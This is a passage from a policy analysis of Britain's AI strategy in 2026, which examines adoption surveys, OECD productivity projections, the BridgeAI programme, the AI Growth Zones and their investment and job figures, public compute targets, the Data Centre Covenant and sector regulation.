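### Inventors and adopters in economic history

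Kendall's argument closely resembles that of Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, though she did not cite him. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through the whole economy, which takes decades, rather than by dominating new industries and collecting the profits.

Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy because its manufacturers used machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. Ding argues that it didn't because American firms used computers across more of the economy. He attributes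 this to what he calls skill infrastructure, the colleges and professional standards that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers. This supports Kendall's emphasis on adoption and her wish to train workers.

Steam and electricity took decades to raise productivity substantially. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts calculated that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830, and that its contribution peaked at about 0.4 percentage points a year between 1850 and 1870, some eighty years after James Watt's patent. Paul David found a similar delay with electricity in the United States. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of factory power in 1899. Productivity surged only in the 1920s, after manufacturers redesigned their factories around motors on individual machines. AI should spread faster,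 because it runs over existing networks, but firms still have to reorganise around it. Kendall expected "an Industrial Revolution in a decade", which would be far quicker than either precedent.

Adopting AI quickly is also different from adopting it broadly and deeply, which is what Kendall praised. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies over two centuries. The delay between new technologies reaching rich countries and reaching poor ones shrank, but the gap in how intensively countries used them widened, and this explains most of the growing gap in incomes. If the same is true of AI, a country that adopts it first but only uses it to draft emails will gain less than one that adopts it later and changes how its firms work.

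Ding's precedents are also weak evidence about a country that adopts technology quickly while buying it from abroad, because the leading adopters made much of the technology themselves. Britain built its own steam engines and the United States its own machine tools. Such a country would still become more productive, but it would pay foreign suppliers and depend on them. Kendall's argument in April for a few British firms that the world cannot do without is closer to the theory Ding rejects. Both theories may be partly right, but they support spending money in different places.

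### The Olympic comparison

Kendall's other precedent was the "no compromise" policy, under which the funding body UK Sport gave the most money to the sports most likely to win medals. UK Sport applied it ruthlessly, cutting all of badminton's funding after the 2016 Games even though a British pair had just won bronze. The policy worked, at least by UK Sport's chosen measure of medals. Cycling and rowing alone won 12 of Britain's 29 golds at the 2012 London Games.

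This approach suited medals because a weak weightlifting team does not slow down the cyclists. A national adoption rate is an average over all firms, so the laggards count as much as the leaders. Broad adoption is more like the number of people who play sport, where the record is much poorer. Sport England's surveys showed about as many adults playing every week in 2016 as in 2012, despite two very successful Games.

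The comparison works better for choosing which AI companies to back, the part of Kendall's strategy described in the previous section, but it would misdirect efforts to increase adoption. The information and communication industry already uses AI heavily, while construction, which has more businesses than any other industry in Britain, barely uses it. A minister who wanted the highest national adoption rate would put money into construction, which was not on Kendall's list of winners.

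### How many British firms use AI

The UK government's press release for the speech, *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands*, said that 1 in 6 British businesses used AI "as of mid-2025". The figure comes from DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026). Interviewers telephoned 3,500 private firms with at least five employees between February and early May 2025. They found that 16 per cent were using at least one AI technology and a further 5 per cent planned to. Just over half of all firms thought AI was not relevant to them. The interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology, so they would have missed employees who used chatbots without telling anyone.

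The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), published on the same day as the speech, reported that about one in five firms use or plan to use AI. It gave rates of 36 per cent for large firms (250 or more employees), 23 per cent for mid-sized firms (50 to 249) and 14 per cent for micro firms (5 to 9).

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which surveys businesses every fortnight, found a higher rate. Its *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) reports that 25 per cent of businesses were using AI in late December 2025. The government confused the two sources. In a note to the press release, officials used ONS rates of 44.4 per cent for large firms and 24.3 per cent for micro firms. If nearly a quarter of the smallest firms used AI, the rate for all firms could not have been 1 in 6. In the assessment, officials made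 the opposite mistake and attributed DSIT's figures by firm size to the ONS. Both sources show higher adoption among large firms, but the government set its G7 aim without an agreed figure for how many British businesses already used AI.

Both surveys have since shown rapid growth in AI use. On 29 October the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published the results of its second round of interviews in *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026). Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that the share of firms using AI had doubled to 32 per cent and the share calling it irrelevant had fallen from 51 to 38 per cent. Interviewing ran from 7 January to 21 April, so nearly all of this growth came too early for the measures in Kendall's speech to have caused it. In July the ONS put AI use among firms with at least 10 employees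 at 35 per cent, up from 12 per cent in late 2023.

Other surveys give much higher figures. The British Chambers of Commerce found that 54 per cent of firms used AI, according to IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026). Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026) reports a figure of 88 per cent from the accounting software company Intuit. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in Britain, the United States, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*.

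| Firms surveyed | Date | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more employees | February to May 2025 | 16% | DSIT |
| All sizes | Late December 2025 | 25% | ONS |
| Five or more employees in the first round | January to April 2026 | 32% | Ingham |
| 10 or more employees | June 2026 | 35% | ONS |
| Mostly small and medium-sized | Published March 2026 | 54% | IT Brief UK |
| Firms whose executives answered | Published February 2026 | 71% | Yotzov and colleagues, as quoted by the ONS |
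| Small businesses | Published November 2026 | 88%, "regularly" | Business Quarter |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from who answers the surveys and what counts as using AI. An executive may say yes if anyone in the company uses AI for anything. Intuit sells software to small businesses, so the people it surveys may be keener on technology than most. The two official series are the safest guide, and their figures are fairly close, with about a third of firms with more than a few employees using AI by mid-2026.

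Adoption figures are a poor guide to how deeply firms use AI. The ONS counts a firm as a user if it ticks any item on a list of technologies, so a florist who writes captions with a chatbot counts the same as a factory run entirely by AI. The average user had 1.4 of these technologies in 2023 and 1.6 in June 2026. Only 10 per cent of users with at least 10 employees said they used AI extensively. Ingham reports that in the government's survey, half of adopters had seen a productivity gain, which they described as modest, and only 14 per cent of businesses considered AI tools highly or critically important. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity over the previous three years. British firms are adopting AI quickly but have so far changed little about how they work, much like factory owners in the early years of electricity.

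### What "fastest in the G7" could mean

Kendall gave no measure, starting figure or deadline for the goal in January. In June, she called it "well within our grasp" in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (2026), but still did not say how to tell whether Britain had reached it. That information was also missing from the government's announcements on the days of the two speeches.

"Fastest" could mean the highest rate of use or the quickest increase, and a different country may lead on each. Italy's statistics agency reported that the share of Italian firms using AI doubled in 2025, from about 8 to 16 per cent. That is as large a proportional rise as Britain's in the government's survey, but Italy's rate was still low. Kendall presumably meant that Britain should end up with the highest rate, since a country does not gain much from rapid growth if its rate remains below that of others.

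In the comparisons the ONS quotes, Britain is close behind the United States in adopting AI. According to research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, 43 per cent of American workers used generative AI in their jobs in early 2026, compared with about 36 per cent of British workers. The British figure was higher than those for France, Germany and Italy. In the executive survey, 78 per cent of American firms and 71 per cent of British ones used AI. Neither comparison, as the ONS reports them, covers Canada or Japan, so they do not establish that Britain is second in the G7.

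Microsoft's estimates give a different order. In January 2026 the company estimated that 44 per cent of working-age people in France used AI, compared with about 39 per cent in Britain and 28 per cent in the United States. These estimates cover use for any purpose, whereas Kendall was mostly interested in the workplace. Intuit's survey shows British small businesses overtaking American ones. Reputable sources therefore disagree about whether Britain is ahead of the United States.

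A fair test would put the same question to firms of the same size at the same time in all seven countries, but the existing surveys were designed separately. The ONS leaves out finance and insurance, so its headline rate would not reflect even complete success in that sector, which Kendall wanted to back. The ONS describes the measurement of AI as a work in progress and aims to settle its priorities by March 2027.

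### The OECD estimate of the gains

The government's economic case for adoption rests mainly on a study from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research body for richer countries. In its labour market assessment, the government wrote that AI could add 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade. The OECD study, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), gives a range of 0.4 to 1.3 points for countries highly exposed to AI. That group includes the United States, so 1.2 may be the upper figure for Britain alone.

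The estimate is a projection. In a policy brief on the study, Filippucci and colleagues explain that they adapted a method from the economist Daron Acemoglu. In simplified form, it multiplies the share of tasks that AI could help with, the share of those for which firms will use it, and the average gain when they do. Acemoglu's numbers in 2024 were roughly 20 per cent, 23 per cent and 15 per cent, which multiply to a gain of about 0.7 per cent over ten years. The OECD's lowest estimate is about 4 per cent over a decade, and its higher one for Britain is nearly 13 per cent. These are not strictly comparable with Acemoglu's figure, which leaves out the extra investment that usually follows a rise in productivity.

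Much therefore depends on the adoption rate, for which the researchers assumed slow, medium and fast scenarios. The difference between the slow and fast scenarios is the best numerical support for Kendall's goal, because it is roughly what Britain stands to gain from adopting AI quickly and well. The scenarios do not show whether the government can bring about the faster one.

Britain does well in the study because it specialises in finance, information technology and other knowledge-intensive services, where AI has the most uses. Several other G7 countries gain up to 50 per cent less. The government suggested that such gains could help narrow Britain's productivity gap with the United States, which it put at about 20 per cent. But in the same passage it said that the United States would gain even more, so on those numbers the gap would widen slightly even as AI made Britain richer.

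The press release for the speech also cited, without a source, "up to £140 billion in annual economic output" from greater adoption. That is a little under 5 per cent of the UK economy, close to the bottom of the OECD range after ten years.

### BridgeAI, sector plans and the June summit

BridgeAI is the programme that deals most directly with adoption. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, launched it in 2023 for agriculture, construction, transport and the creative industries, where AI was still rare. It gives firms advice, training and grants to try out AI, and helps them find suppliers. Kendall said in January that it would support "thousands of businesses" before the end of the Parliament.

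The size of BridgeAI's expansion is unclear. At the summit in June, Kendall said the government was expanding the scheme "to £100m", which describes a total. The UK government's press release that day, *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, said it was expanding the scheme "with £100m", which sounds like an addition. Innovate UK had already advertised the original programme as worth £100 million, so if £100m is the new total, it is hard to see what had grown.

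BridgeAI now also matches British companies with British AI. This should help the start-ups that the government wants to support, but it may slow adoption where the best product is foreign. Kendall did not say whether supporting start-ups or speeding up adoption took priority.

A smaller sum, £5 million for each AI Growth Zone, is for training local workers and helping local businesses adopt AI. The government chooses the zones mainly for their land and power supply, so this money will not necessarily go where the most firms need help.

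The sector plans come from the Modern Industrial Strategy of June 2025, in which the government chose eight sectors for growth: advanced manufacturing, clean energy, the creative industries, defence, digital and technologies, financial services, life sciences, and professional and business services. It appointed "AI champions" from industry to write an adoption plan for each. It published most of the plans at the summit and the financial services plan later. The eight sectors do not include construction, retail, transport or hospitality, where DSIT had found that between 86 and 90 per cent of firms neither used AI nor planned to. BridgeAI covers construction and transport, so retail and hospitality have the least dedicated support.

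At the summit, on 8 June at the Science Museum in London, the UK government brought these measures together in a package of more than £200 million. Besides BridgeAI and the Growth Zone money, it promised £53 million for new initiatives, including more "Tech Towns" modelled on Barnsley in South Yorkshire and up to 50 company placements for master's students on AI scholarships. It also announced a prize for employers that use AI in ways that help their workers.

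More than 30 organisations, including BT, Rolls-Royce, HSBC and Microsoft, agreed to share information about how they use AI. Their experience may be useful to other large companies. But most are big or already specialise in technology, and several sell AI, so they can tell the government little about why a small building firm has not tried AI.

### Whether the tools can change the rate

The £200 million package is small for a national goal, at roughly £140 for each of Britain's 1.4 million or so businesses with employees. Even if BridgeAI reached 10,000 of them, that would be less than 1 per cent. Programmes of this size can test methods that other firms later copy, but they will not noticeably raise the national adoption figure by themselves. That figure doubled in a year largely without them, and cheap, easy-to-use tools probably contributed far more. The most common uses in the government's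 2026 survey were simple ones such as generating text.

Public money may matter more for helping firms take the harder step from light use of AI to reorganising around it. In *More than Just Plug & Play*, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that good management in British firms is more closely linked to adopting AI than to adopting other technologies. Firms that were good at setting targets were more likely to use AI. Similarly, Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen showed in 2012 that American-owned companies in Britain got more out of information technology than other companies there, and traced much of the difference to how the owners managed people. These findings suggest that management advice may be worth at least as much to firms as a grant for software.

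The management scholar Feng Li argues in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* that the government has misread why firms hold back from adopting AI. He thinks they do so because the risks outweigh the rewards, not because they lack talent. He blames unclear liability, uncertain regulation, fragmented data and weak independent checks that AI systems work as they should. He argues that training workers without fixing these problems shifts the burden onto individuals.

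The survey evidence only partly supports Li. Ingham reports that 65 per cent of firms not using AI cited the lack of a clear business case or proven return, which fits his view. But 67 per cent of adopters and 78 per cent of those planning to adopt cited limited skills or understanding. The ONS found that regulation was a less common obstacle than a lack of expertise. Li may still be right about large-scale uses, where a mistake could be expensive, since most firms in these surveys have not reached that stage. The government already had an £11 million fund for assurance, one of the gaps he names, by the June summit.

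The adoption programme continued after Kendall's departure. The Cabinet Office took over the sector plans and updated its page for them, *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026), on 16 November. Ten days later, Business Quarter's *Treasury extends financial services AI initiative* (2026) reported that the Treasury had reappointed its two financial services champions, Harriet Rees and Rohit Dhawan, to carry on with their sector's plan into 2027.

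## AI Growth Zones, public computing power and public data

Kendall told her Bloomberg audience that Britain should not try to outdo the United States or China on data centres, but computing power still came first in her review of the action plan. She described two very different programmes. In AI Growth Zones, private companies build data centres with government help and own them. The AI Research Resource gives British researchers and start-ups free use of publicly funded supercomputers and cloud capacity.

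### How an AI Growth Zone works

The government invited regional authorities, local authorities and companies to register interest between 10 and 28 February 2025, and opened formal applications on 30 April, according to its notice *AI Growth Zones* (2025). *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), describes the zones as able to support data centres of more than 500 megawatts (MW). Four sites of that size would match the current capacity of all Britain's data centres, about 2 gigawatts (GW).

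DSIT's November 2025 policy paper, *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, sets out the help that comes with designation. DSIT called the wait for a grid connection the biggest single obstacle. Speculative projects fill the queue, so the department planned to remove them and give zones priority for the capacity this frees. It also planned to let zones reserve capacity at a particular connection point, to offer them engineering advice and to explore ways for developers to build their own high-voltage lines. It hoped these measures would cut the wait by up to five years.

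On planning, DSIT promised a £4.5 million national team to help councils assess applications. Ministers could also protect land for a zone or take over a decision. This help is probably worth less than the grid connection, because the government has made planning easier for data centres everywhere in England. Councils must now give "substantial weight" to the national need for them. Elsham in North Lincolnshire is not in any of the five zones, but the Royal Geographical Society notes that Britain's largest planned AI campus, on a former airfield there, won approval in March 2026.

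Scottish wind farms often generate more power than the lines to England can carry, and the system operator then pays them to switch off. A data centre nearby can use some of that power, and DSIT wanted to pass the savings on to the data centre through an electricity discount. From April 2027 the discount would be up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in north-east England. A 500 MW data centre running at full capacity uses 4.38 million megawatt-hours a year, so the Scottish rate would be worth at most £105 million a year. DSIT's estimate of up to £80 million presumably allows for periods of lower power use. The Welsh and Oxfordshire zones are outside the eligible areas.

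DSIT said the discount would cost other customers nothing. That is plausible on windy days, but data centres also run on calm days, when other power stations have to meet the extra demand. The discount may also be too small to sway many companies. It is roughly a tenth of what large industrial users pay for electricity, and Clark and colleagues cite a finding by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States.

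Companies pay for the buildings and the chips. American firms lead the two largest projects, with QTS, owned by the investment company Blackstone, in Northumberland and Vantage Data Centers in South Wales. Apart from the discount, the direct public contribution is small and includes the £5 million per zone for local AI adoption. The National Wealth Fund, a state-owned investor, and UK Export Finance can also support projects. In England, councils will keep all the growth in business rates from their zones for 25 years, which DSIT valued at £5 million to £10 million a year per completed site. This arrangement and the discount, two of the main financial benefits, both start in April 2027.

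### The five zones by late 2026

Culham in Oxfordshire became the pilot zone in January 2025. The UK Atomic Energy Authority has its headquarters there, so the site has public land and a strong grid connection. The government planned data centres of up to 500 MW. A year later it was still exploring how to power them with renewables and small modular reactors, according to CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), and Britain has no small modular reactors yet. In March 2026 ministers promised £45 million for Sunrise, a supercomputer for fusion research at Culham, but this public research machine is much smaller than the planned commercial development.

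The North East zone, designated in September 2025, has two main sites. The larger is at Cambois, near Blyth, where the battery company Britishvolt promised 3,000 jobs before it collapsed in January 2023. Corner (2026) reports in *Is Blyth's data centre another false dawn?* that a rescue by an Australian firm failed and the receivers sold the land to Blackstone in 2024 as the site for a £10 billion data centre campus. Ten data centres in the region already had planning permission by March 2025, six months before the government created the zone, according to EuropeanPowell (2026) in *Zoned by the Applicants*. The zone may speed the project up, but the project did not originate with it. In late November 2026, Clark and colleagues still described what the campus "could house".

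The second site, Cobalt Park in North Tyneside, was to host part of Stargate UK, a project by OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the British data centre company Nscale. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, blaming energy costs and regulation.

The South Wales zone runs along the M4 motorway between Newport and Bridgend. Startups Magazine's *Government unveils major AI investment package to power UK growth* puts private investment in the zone, developed with Vantage and Microsoft, at £10 billion. The North Wales zone covers sites in Anglesey and Gwynedd. The UK government has promoted that zone's location near planned small modular reactors, but those are unlikely to generate power before the 2030s, too late for an AI programme with targets for 2030. Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* (2026), a briefing for the Welsh Parliament published in July, lists electricity demand, grid capacity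 and water among the questions Wales still had to settle.

Lanarkshire has the firmest evidence of progress. The government promised £8.2 billion of private investment and 3,400 jobs when it designated the zone in January 2026. In August, the developer DataVita secured a £300 million financing package to expand its existing data centre and build a second, according to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026). DataVita's managing director said that work was well advanced and that customers had contracted for every megawatt. But £300 million is less than 4 per cent of the promised total, and the National Wealth Fund guaranteed £202 million of the package, so the state carries much of the risk on a privately owned project.

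Projects outside the zones were also in trouble. Nscale had promised to build Britain's largest "sovereign" AI data centre at Loughton in Essex by 2026. The project fell behind schedule, and Microsoft, the intended main tenant, withdrew in October, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*. The chancellor, John Healey, promised faster grid connections in his Budget that month. Koopman (2026), in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*, pointed out that projects were also stalling in planning, which faster connections do not solve.

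### What the investment totals count

Over two days in January, ministers and officials gave three different totals for investment.

| Source | Zones | Jobs | Investment | What the money appears to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's speech, 28 January | 4 | More than 10,000 | £100 billion | What DSIT thought its reforms could attract |
| Progress update, 29 January | 5 | More than 15,000 | £28.2 billion | Developers' plans for particular zones |
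| Infographic, 29 January | 5 | Not given | £68 billion | Pledges since January 2025, apparently including projects outside the zones |

Kendall's count of four AI Growth Zones was correct when she gave it. It differs from the count in the progress update because the government did not announce the Lanarkshire zone until 29 January.

Her £100 billion figure is harder to defend. In its November paper, DSIT said its grid, pricing and planning measures would unlock "up to £100 billion of additional investment" and create more than ten thousand jobs. That was an estimate for the whole programme, including zones that did not exist yet. CMS's *AI Growth Zones* (2025) also describes the £100 billion as a sum the government planned to unlock. In the speech, Kendall attached both figures to the four zones "already launched" and left out the words "up to". The next day's infographic put all the investment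 pledged since January 2025 at £68 billion, which is less than the amount she attributed to those four zones.

The £28.2 billion is closer to real projects. The UK government gave no breakdown, but £10 billion for Blyth, £10 billion for South Wales and £8.2 billion for Lanarkshire add up to exactly that. If this is how officials reached the total, it includes nothing for Culham or North Wales. It also leaves out a further £20 billion that the government had advertised for the North East. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption used a freedom of information request to find out what the £20 billion was. DSIT replied that it was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. (£20 billion plus Lanarkshire's £8.2 billion also makes £28.2 billion, but then South Wales would count for nothing, which seems less likely.)

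In the update, ministers said the zones were "generating" this investment. *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?*, a briefing from Parliament's science office (POST), more accurately called it "planned".

The £68 billion figure seems to be the broadest of the three. The UK government gave only "DSIT Analysis" as its source and did not list it with the zones. It probably includes most of the £28.2 billion and the large promises that American technology companies made during President Trump's state visit in September 2025, so the two figures should not be added together.

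These totals count pledges rather than money spent. A pledge can include spending that a company had already planned, and the company can later withdraw, as Microsoft did from Loughton. In March 2026 the Guardian published an investigation into what it called "phantom investments" in British AI. According to Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026), the investigation argued that some of the money may not be new and that some of the promised jobs are unaccounted for.

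### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

The job figures have a weaker basis than the investment figures. EuropeanPowell, who advised Spotlight on Corruption on its report about the zones, traces most of the job figures to one developer. DSIT acknowledged that its promise of 5,000 jobs in the North East relied on the developer's estimates, and that it had reused the figure for South Wales. It then scaled the same number down to get 3,400 for Lanarkshire. The government commissioned an outside estimate only for North Wales, where the consultancy Oxford Economics also arrived at about 3,400. The four figures total 16,800, which fits the update's "more than 15,000", but a mistake in the developer's estimate would affect the figures for three of the four zones.

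A minister said that of the 1,600 direct jobs in the North East, 1,200 would be in construction and 400 would be permanent. The rest of the 5,000 jobs are presumably at suppliers and in local businesses where workers spend their wages. Clark and colleagues also give 400 as the number of full-time jobs on the Blyth site, including shift managers, electricians, security guards and administrators. On a £10 billion campus, that is one permanent job for every £25 million invested. If the other zones had the same proportions, the 15,000 promised jobs would include about 1,200 permanent posts running data centres.

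Construction jobs still matter, especially if a company puts up ten buildings over several years. Data centres also support work elsewhere, because other businesses depend on their computing. Clark and colleagues report an estimate by the trade association techUK that the industry contributes £4.7 billion a year to the economy. But those benefits go to customers all over the country. Kendall said AI was already creating good jobs "in our AI growth zones", and gave the examples of Newcastle, home of the software company Sage, and Bristol, home of the chip designer Graphcore. Both firms are much older than the zones, and Bristol is not in one.

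### The AI Research Resource and the twentyfold target

The public computing programme is smaller and has a clearer target. The UK government measures capacity in exaFLOPs, one exaFLOP being a billion billion calculations per second. By its figures, capacity rose from 2 exaFLOPs in 2024 to 21 in 2025 and should reach 420 by 2030. The twentyfold increase is therefore measured from 2025; from 2024, it would be 210-fold. To reach the target, capacity has to grow by about 82 per cent a year for five years.

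These figures are for low-precision calculations, which are precise enough for AI models, so the numbers are much higher than in the usual supercomputer rankings. Isambard-AI in Bristol reached about 0.2 exaFLOPs on the standard scientific test in 2025 and ranked eleventh in the world.

Isambard-AI accounts for nearly all of the existing capacity. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and reaching 420 exaFLOPs would take about 109,000 of the same type. The American company xAI had around 200,000 chips, most of them of similar power, at its Memphis site in 2025. Even if the programme fully succeeds, Britain will have less public computing power in 2030 than xAI had in 2025. That is consistent with Kendall's advice not to compete on size. A modest free machine can still be extremely valuable to a university group that could never afford to rent the equivalent.

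Public computing power is limited enough that start-ups and researchers could end up competing for it. Isambard-AI can supply about 48 million chip-hours a year, and the Sovereign AI Unit offers start-ups up to 1 million each. Six companies taking the maximum would use an eighth of the machine's annual capacity.

The other two machines Kendall mentioned were at earlier stages. Cambridge already had a supercomputer named DAWN, and the government put £36 million into increasing capacity there sixfold by spring 2026. In August 2024, shortly after taking office, Labour cancelled the Conservatives' plan for an £800 million machine in Edinburgh. The following June, it promised up to £750 million for a new one there. If the new machine is also the mixed-chip supercomputer in the AI Hardware Plan, it has to both serve scientists and provide a market for British chip designers, who may not have finished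 products when the scientists need them.

Ministers also gave two figures for the cost of the twentyfold expansion. Kendall said the government was putting £1 billion into the AI Research Resource, while Starmer said in the progress update that £2 billion would expand Britain's compute twentyfold. SHMA's *Challenges in the UK's data centre revolution* describes the £2 billion as the spending limit for all public computing up to 2030, under a July 2025 government plan. That total most likely includes Kendall's £1 billion and the £750 million for Edinburgh, with up to £250 million left over. Starmer therefore seems to have presented the budget for all public computing as the cost of the twentyfold expansion alone. Both sums are multi-year commitments, and much of the money was still unspent in 2026.

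### The National Data Library and health records

Kendall also called public data "a key, strategic national asset". The government gave the National Data Library over £100 million in the 2025 Spending Review to make valuable public sector data easier for researchers and companies to use. By January 2026 it had published guidelines on preparing government datasets for AI and asked researchers and firms which data they wanted. These were sensible first steps, but they fell far short of the "unlocking" Kendall described. The government also wants to link a new data facility to Isambard-AI and an existing one to the Edinburgh machine, so that researchers can run models on sensitive records in a secure place without taking copies away.

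The Health Data Research Service is a larger and more sensitive project. The government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, have committed up to £600 million to it, including up to £100 million from Wellcome. Researchers currently have to apply to several bodies for NHS data, and the service is supposed to give them one secure point of access. Baroness Nicola Blackwood became its chair in November 2025 and Dr Melanie Ivarsson its chief executive in January 2026. The main risk is losing public trust. The NHS abandoned an earlier scheme, care.data, in 2016 after a row over consent, and more than a million people opted out of data sharing in 2021 when the NHS tried to collect GP records. Another backlash like these would be politically damaging and would also weaken the research, because the data is most valuable when it covers nearly everyone.

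### The Data Centre Covenant

Opposition to data centres grew during 2026. Healey responded in the October Budget with a package that Woollacott (2026), in *Data Centre Covenant*, described as an attempt to drive growth while keeping local communities on side. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) sets five tests for developers. They should:

- cover any energy costs they create, so that households do not pay them;
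- agree a Local Benefit Plan with the community, with "substantial investment" linked to the size of the project;
- limit water use, reuse waste heat where practical and publish annual energy and water figures;
- create lasting jobs and paid apprenticeships, and give priority to British suppliers, including makers of AI hardware;
- strengthen national security.

The tests are voluntary for most data centres. "Strategic" ones must meet them to qualify for faster grid connections and help with planning. "Exceptionally strategic" ones may also generate their own power, for example with gas turbines, while they wait for the grid. Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026) pointed out that the Treasury had not yet defined which sites were strategic and had set no minimum payment for a Local Benefit Plan.

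The Treasury justified the policy by estimating that Britain needs 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030. Five zones of 500 MW would supply only 2.5 GW, so ministers need much larger zones or many more sites elsewhere. That gives developers a strong bargaining position, because a government short of capacity will find it hard to refuse help to a project that narrowly fails one of the five tests.

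### Electricity and water

Data centres use about 2.5 per cent of Britain's electricity, and Clark and colleagues report that this is expected to rise fourfold by 2030. Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, which coordinates campaigns against data centres there, told Alexander (2026) that the Covenant was "completely lacking in teeth" and would throw Britain's climate commitments "under the bus". Scotland alone has at least 6 GW of proposed data centres, as much as the Treasury wants for the whole UK.

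The Treasury had argued in the Covenant that new customers can lower bills by sharing the fixed costs of the energy system. This is correct when a data centre uses spare capacity on existing lines. If serving it requires new lines and power stations, the fixed costs rise too, and the effect on bills depends on how much the developer pays. The Treasury's position on emissions is weaker, because gas turbines burn fossil fuel and "temporary" could mean several years if the grid connection is late.

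The environmental test is not very demanding for the largest companies. New facilities should achieve a Power Usage Effectiveness of 1.3 or better, meaning that cooling and other overheads add no more than 30 per cent to the electricity the computers use. Google reports about 10 per cent for its own data centres. One reason for leniency is that cooling systems that save water often use more electricity. Water matters most at Culham, because the Environment Agency classes the Thames Water area as seriously short of water. The Covenant favours closed-loop systems, which recirculate the same water, but sets no limit on how much a site may take.

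### Local consent

The main complaint about consent is that communities heard about the zones too late to influence them. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out*, published the day before the Budget, found that 84 per cent of ministers' stakeholder meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026 were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met no environmental organisations and two community groups, both after choosing the groups' areas as zones. One of these groups, from Chapelhall in Lanarkshire, met Kendall on the day the zone was announced.

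The campaigners also found that the government had held no national consultation on AI data centres, although Germany, Canada and Ireland had each consulted widely on theirs. They asked for a moratorium until strict rules were in place. Ministers would not agree to slow down, and in November the growth minister said data centres would continue as "essential infrastructure" (Chen, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*, 2026).

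Meeting counts are an imperfect measure of influence, and a programme that relies on private investors will involve many meetings with them. Residents can also object through the planning system, but in practice they were often dealing with the developer. QTS sent out 115,000 leaflets in the North East, and Vantage asked people in Bridgend a leading question, why they thought data centres were important to Wales. The Covenant gives residents a say in how to spend a developer's money, but not in whether the government chooses their area. Woodgate reports in *Data centres in Wales* that the Welsh minister Adam Price thinks it crucial for Wales to benefit from hosting data centres, and expects local acceptance to depend on how much it benefits.

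### Foreign ownership

The Treasury argues that Britain should build at home because it cannot rely on overseas infrastructure for the NHS, defence and other critical services. DSIT had earlier called its approach "pragmatic not isolationist", with some computing remaining abroad. Ministers have more control over a data centre in Britain than one in Virginia because they can regulate it, tax it and protect its power supply. An undersea cable failure also will not cut it off.

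But a data centre in Britain may still belong to an American company. American law can require American companies to hand over data they hold abroad, and a parent company in the United States can change its prices or cancel an expansion. The owners also decide whom to serve. The zone policy reserves no capacity for British firms or public bodies, so a data centre in Blyth could mostly run an American company's models for customers elsewhere. The Covenant's preference for British suppliers applies to who builds and equips the sites. If ministers want the sites to protect the country when computing power is scarce, they will also need contracts that give British users a right to use the machines.

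## Relaxing rules for business: the AI Growth Lab and the Regulatory Innovation Office

Kendall described the government's "pragmatic approach on regulation" as not burdening business with unnecessary red tape. Later in the Bloomberg speech, she said it was tackling regulations that hold back the safe adoption of AI. The two statements are compatible. Britain has few rules written specifically for AI, but AI products still have to obey the laws on medicine, finance, transport and so on, many of which assume that a person is doing the work.

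### Sector regulators and the EU's AI Act

Britain regulates AI through existing laws and regulators in areas such as data protection, competition, product safety and employment, as Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) explains. The Conservative government set out this approach in a 2023 white paper, and Labour kept it. The white paper gave regulators five principles to apply, including fairness and transparency, but no new powers. Under this approach, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) deals with AI in medical devices, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) with AI in lending and investment, and the Information Commissioner's Office with AI that uses personal data.

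This lets people who know the industry make the decisions. But it also means one product can fall under several regulators, or partly under none. Software that screens job applicants, for example, raises questions of data protection and discrimination, which different bodies handle, and no regulator is responsible for AI in recruitment as a whole.

The EU chose a single law, the AI Act of 2024. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that select job applicants or assess people for credit. Their developers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. In July 2026 an amendment postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. So for now, British and EU rules on high-risk systems differ less in practice than on paper. A British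 firm that sells such a system in the EU will eventually have to follow the AI Act, however relaxed Britain's own rules are.

### The Regulatory Innovation Office and the hospital drones

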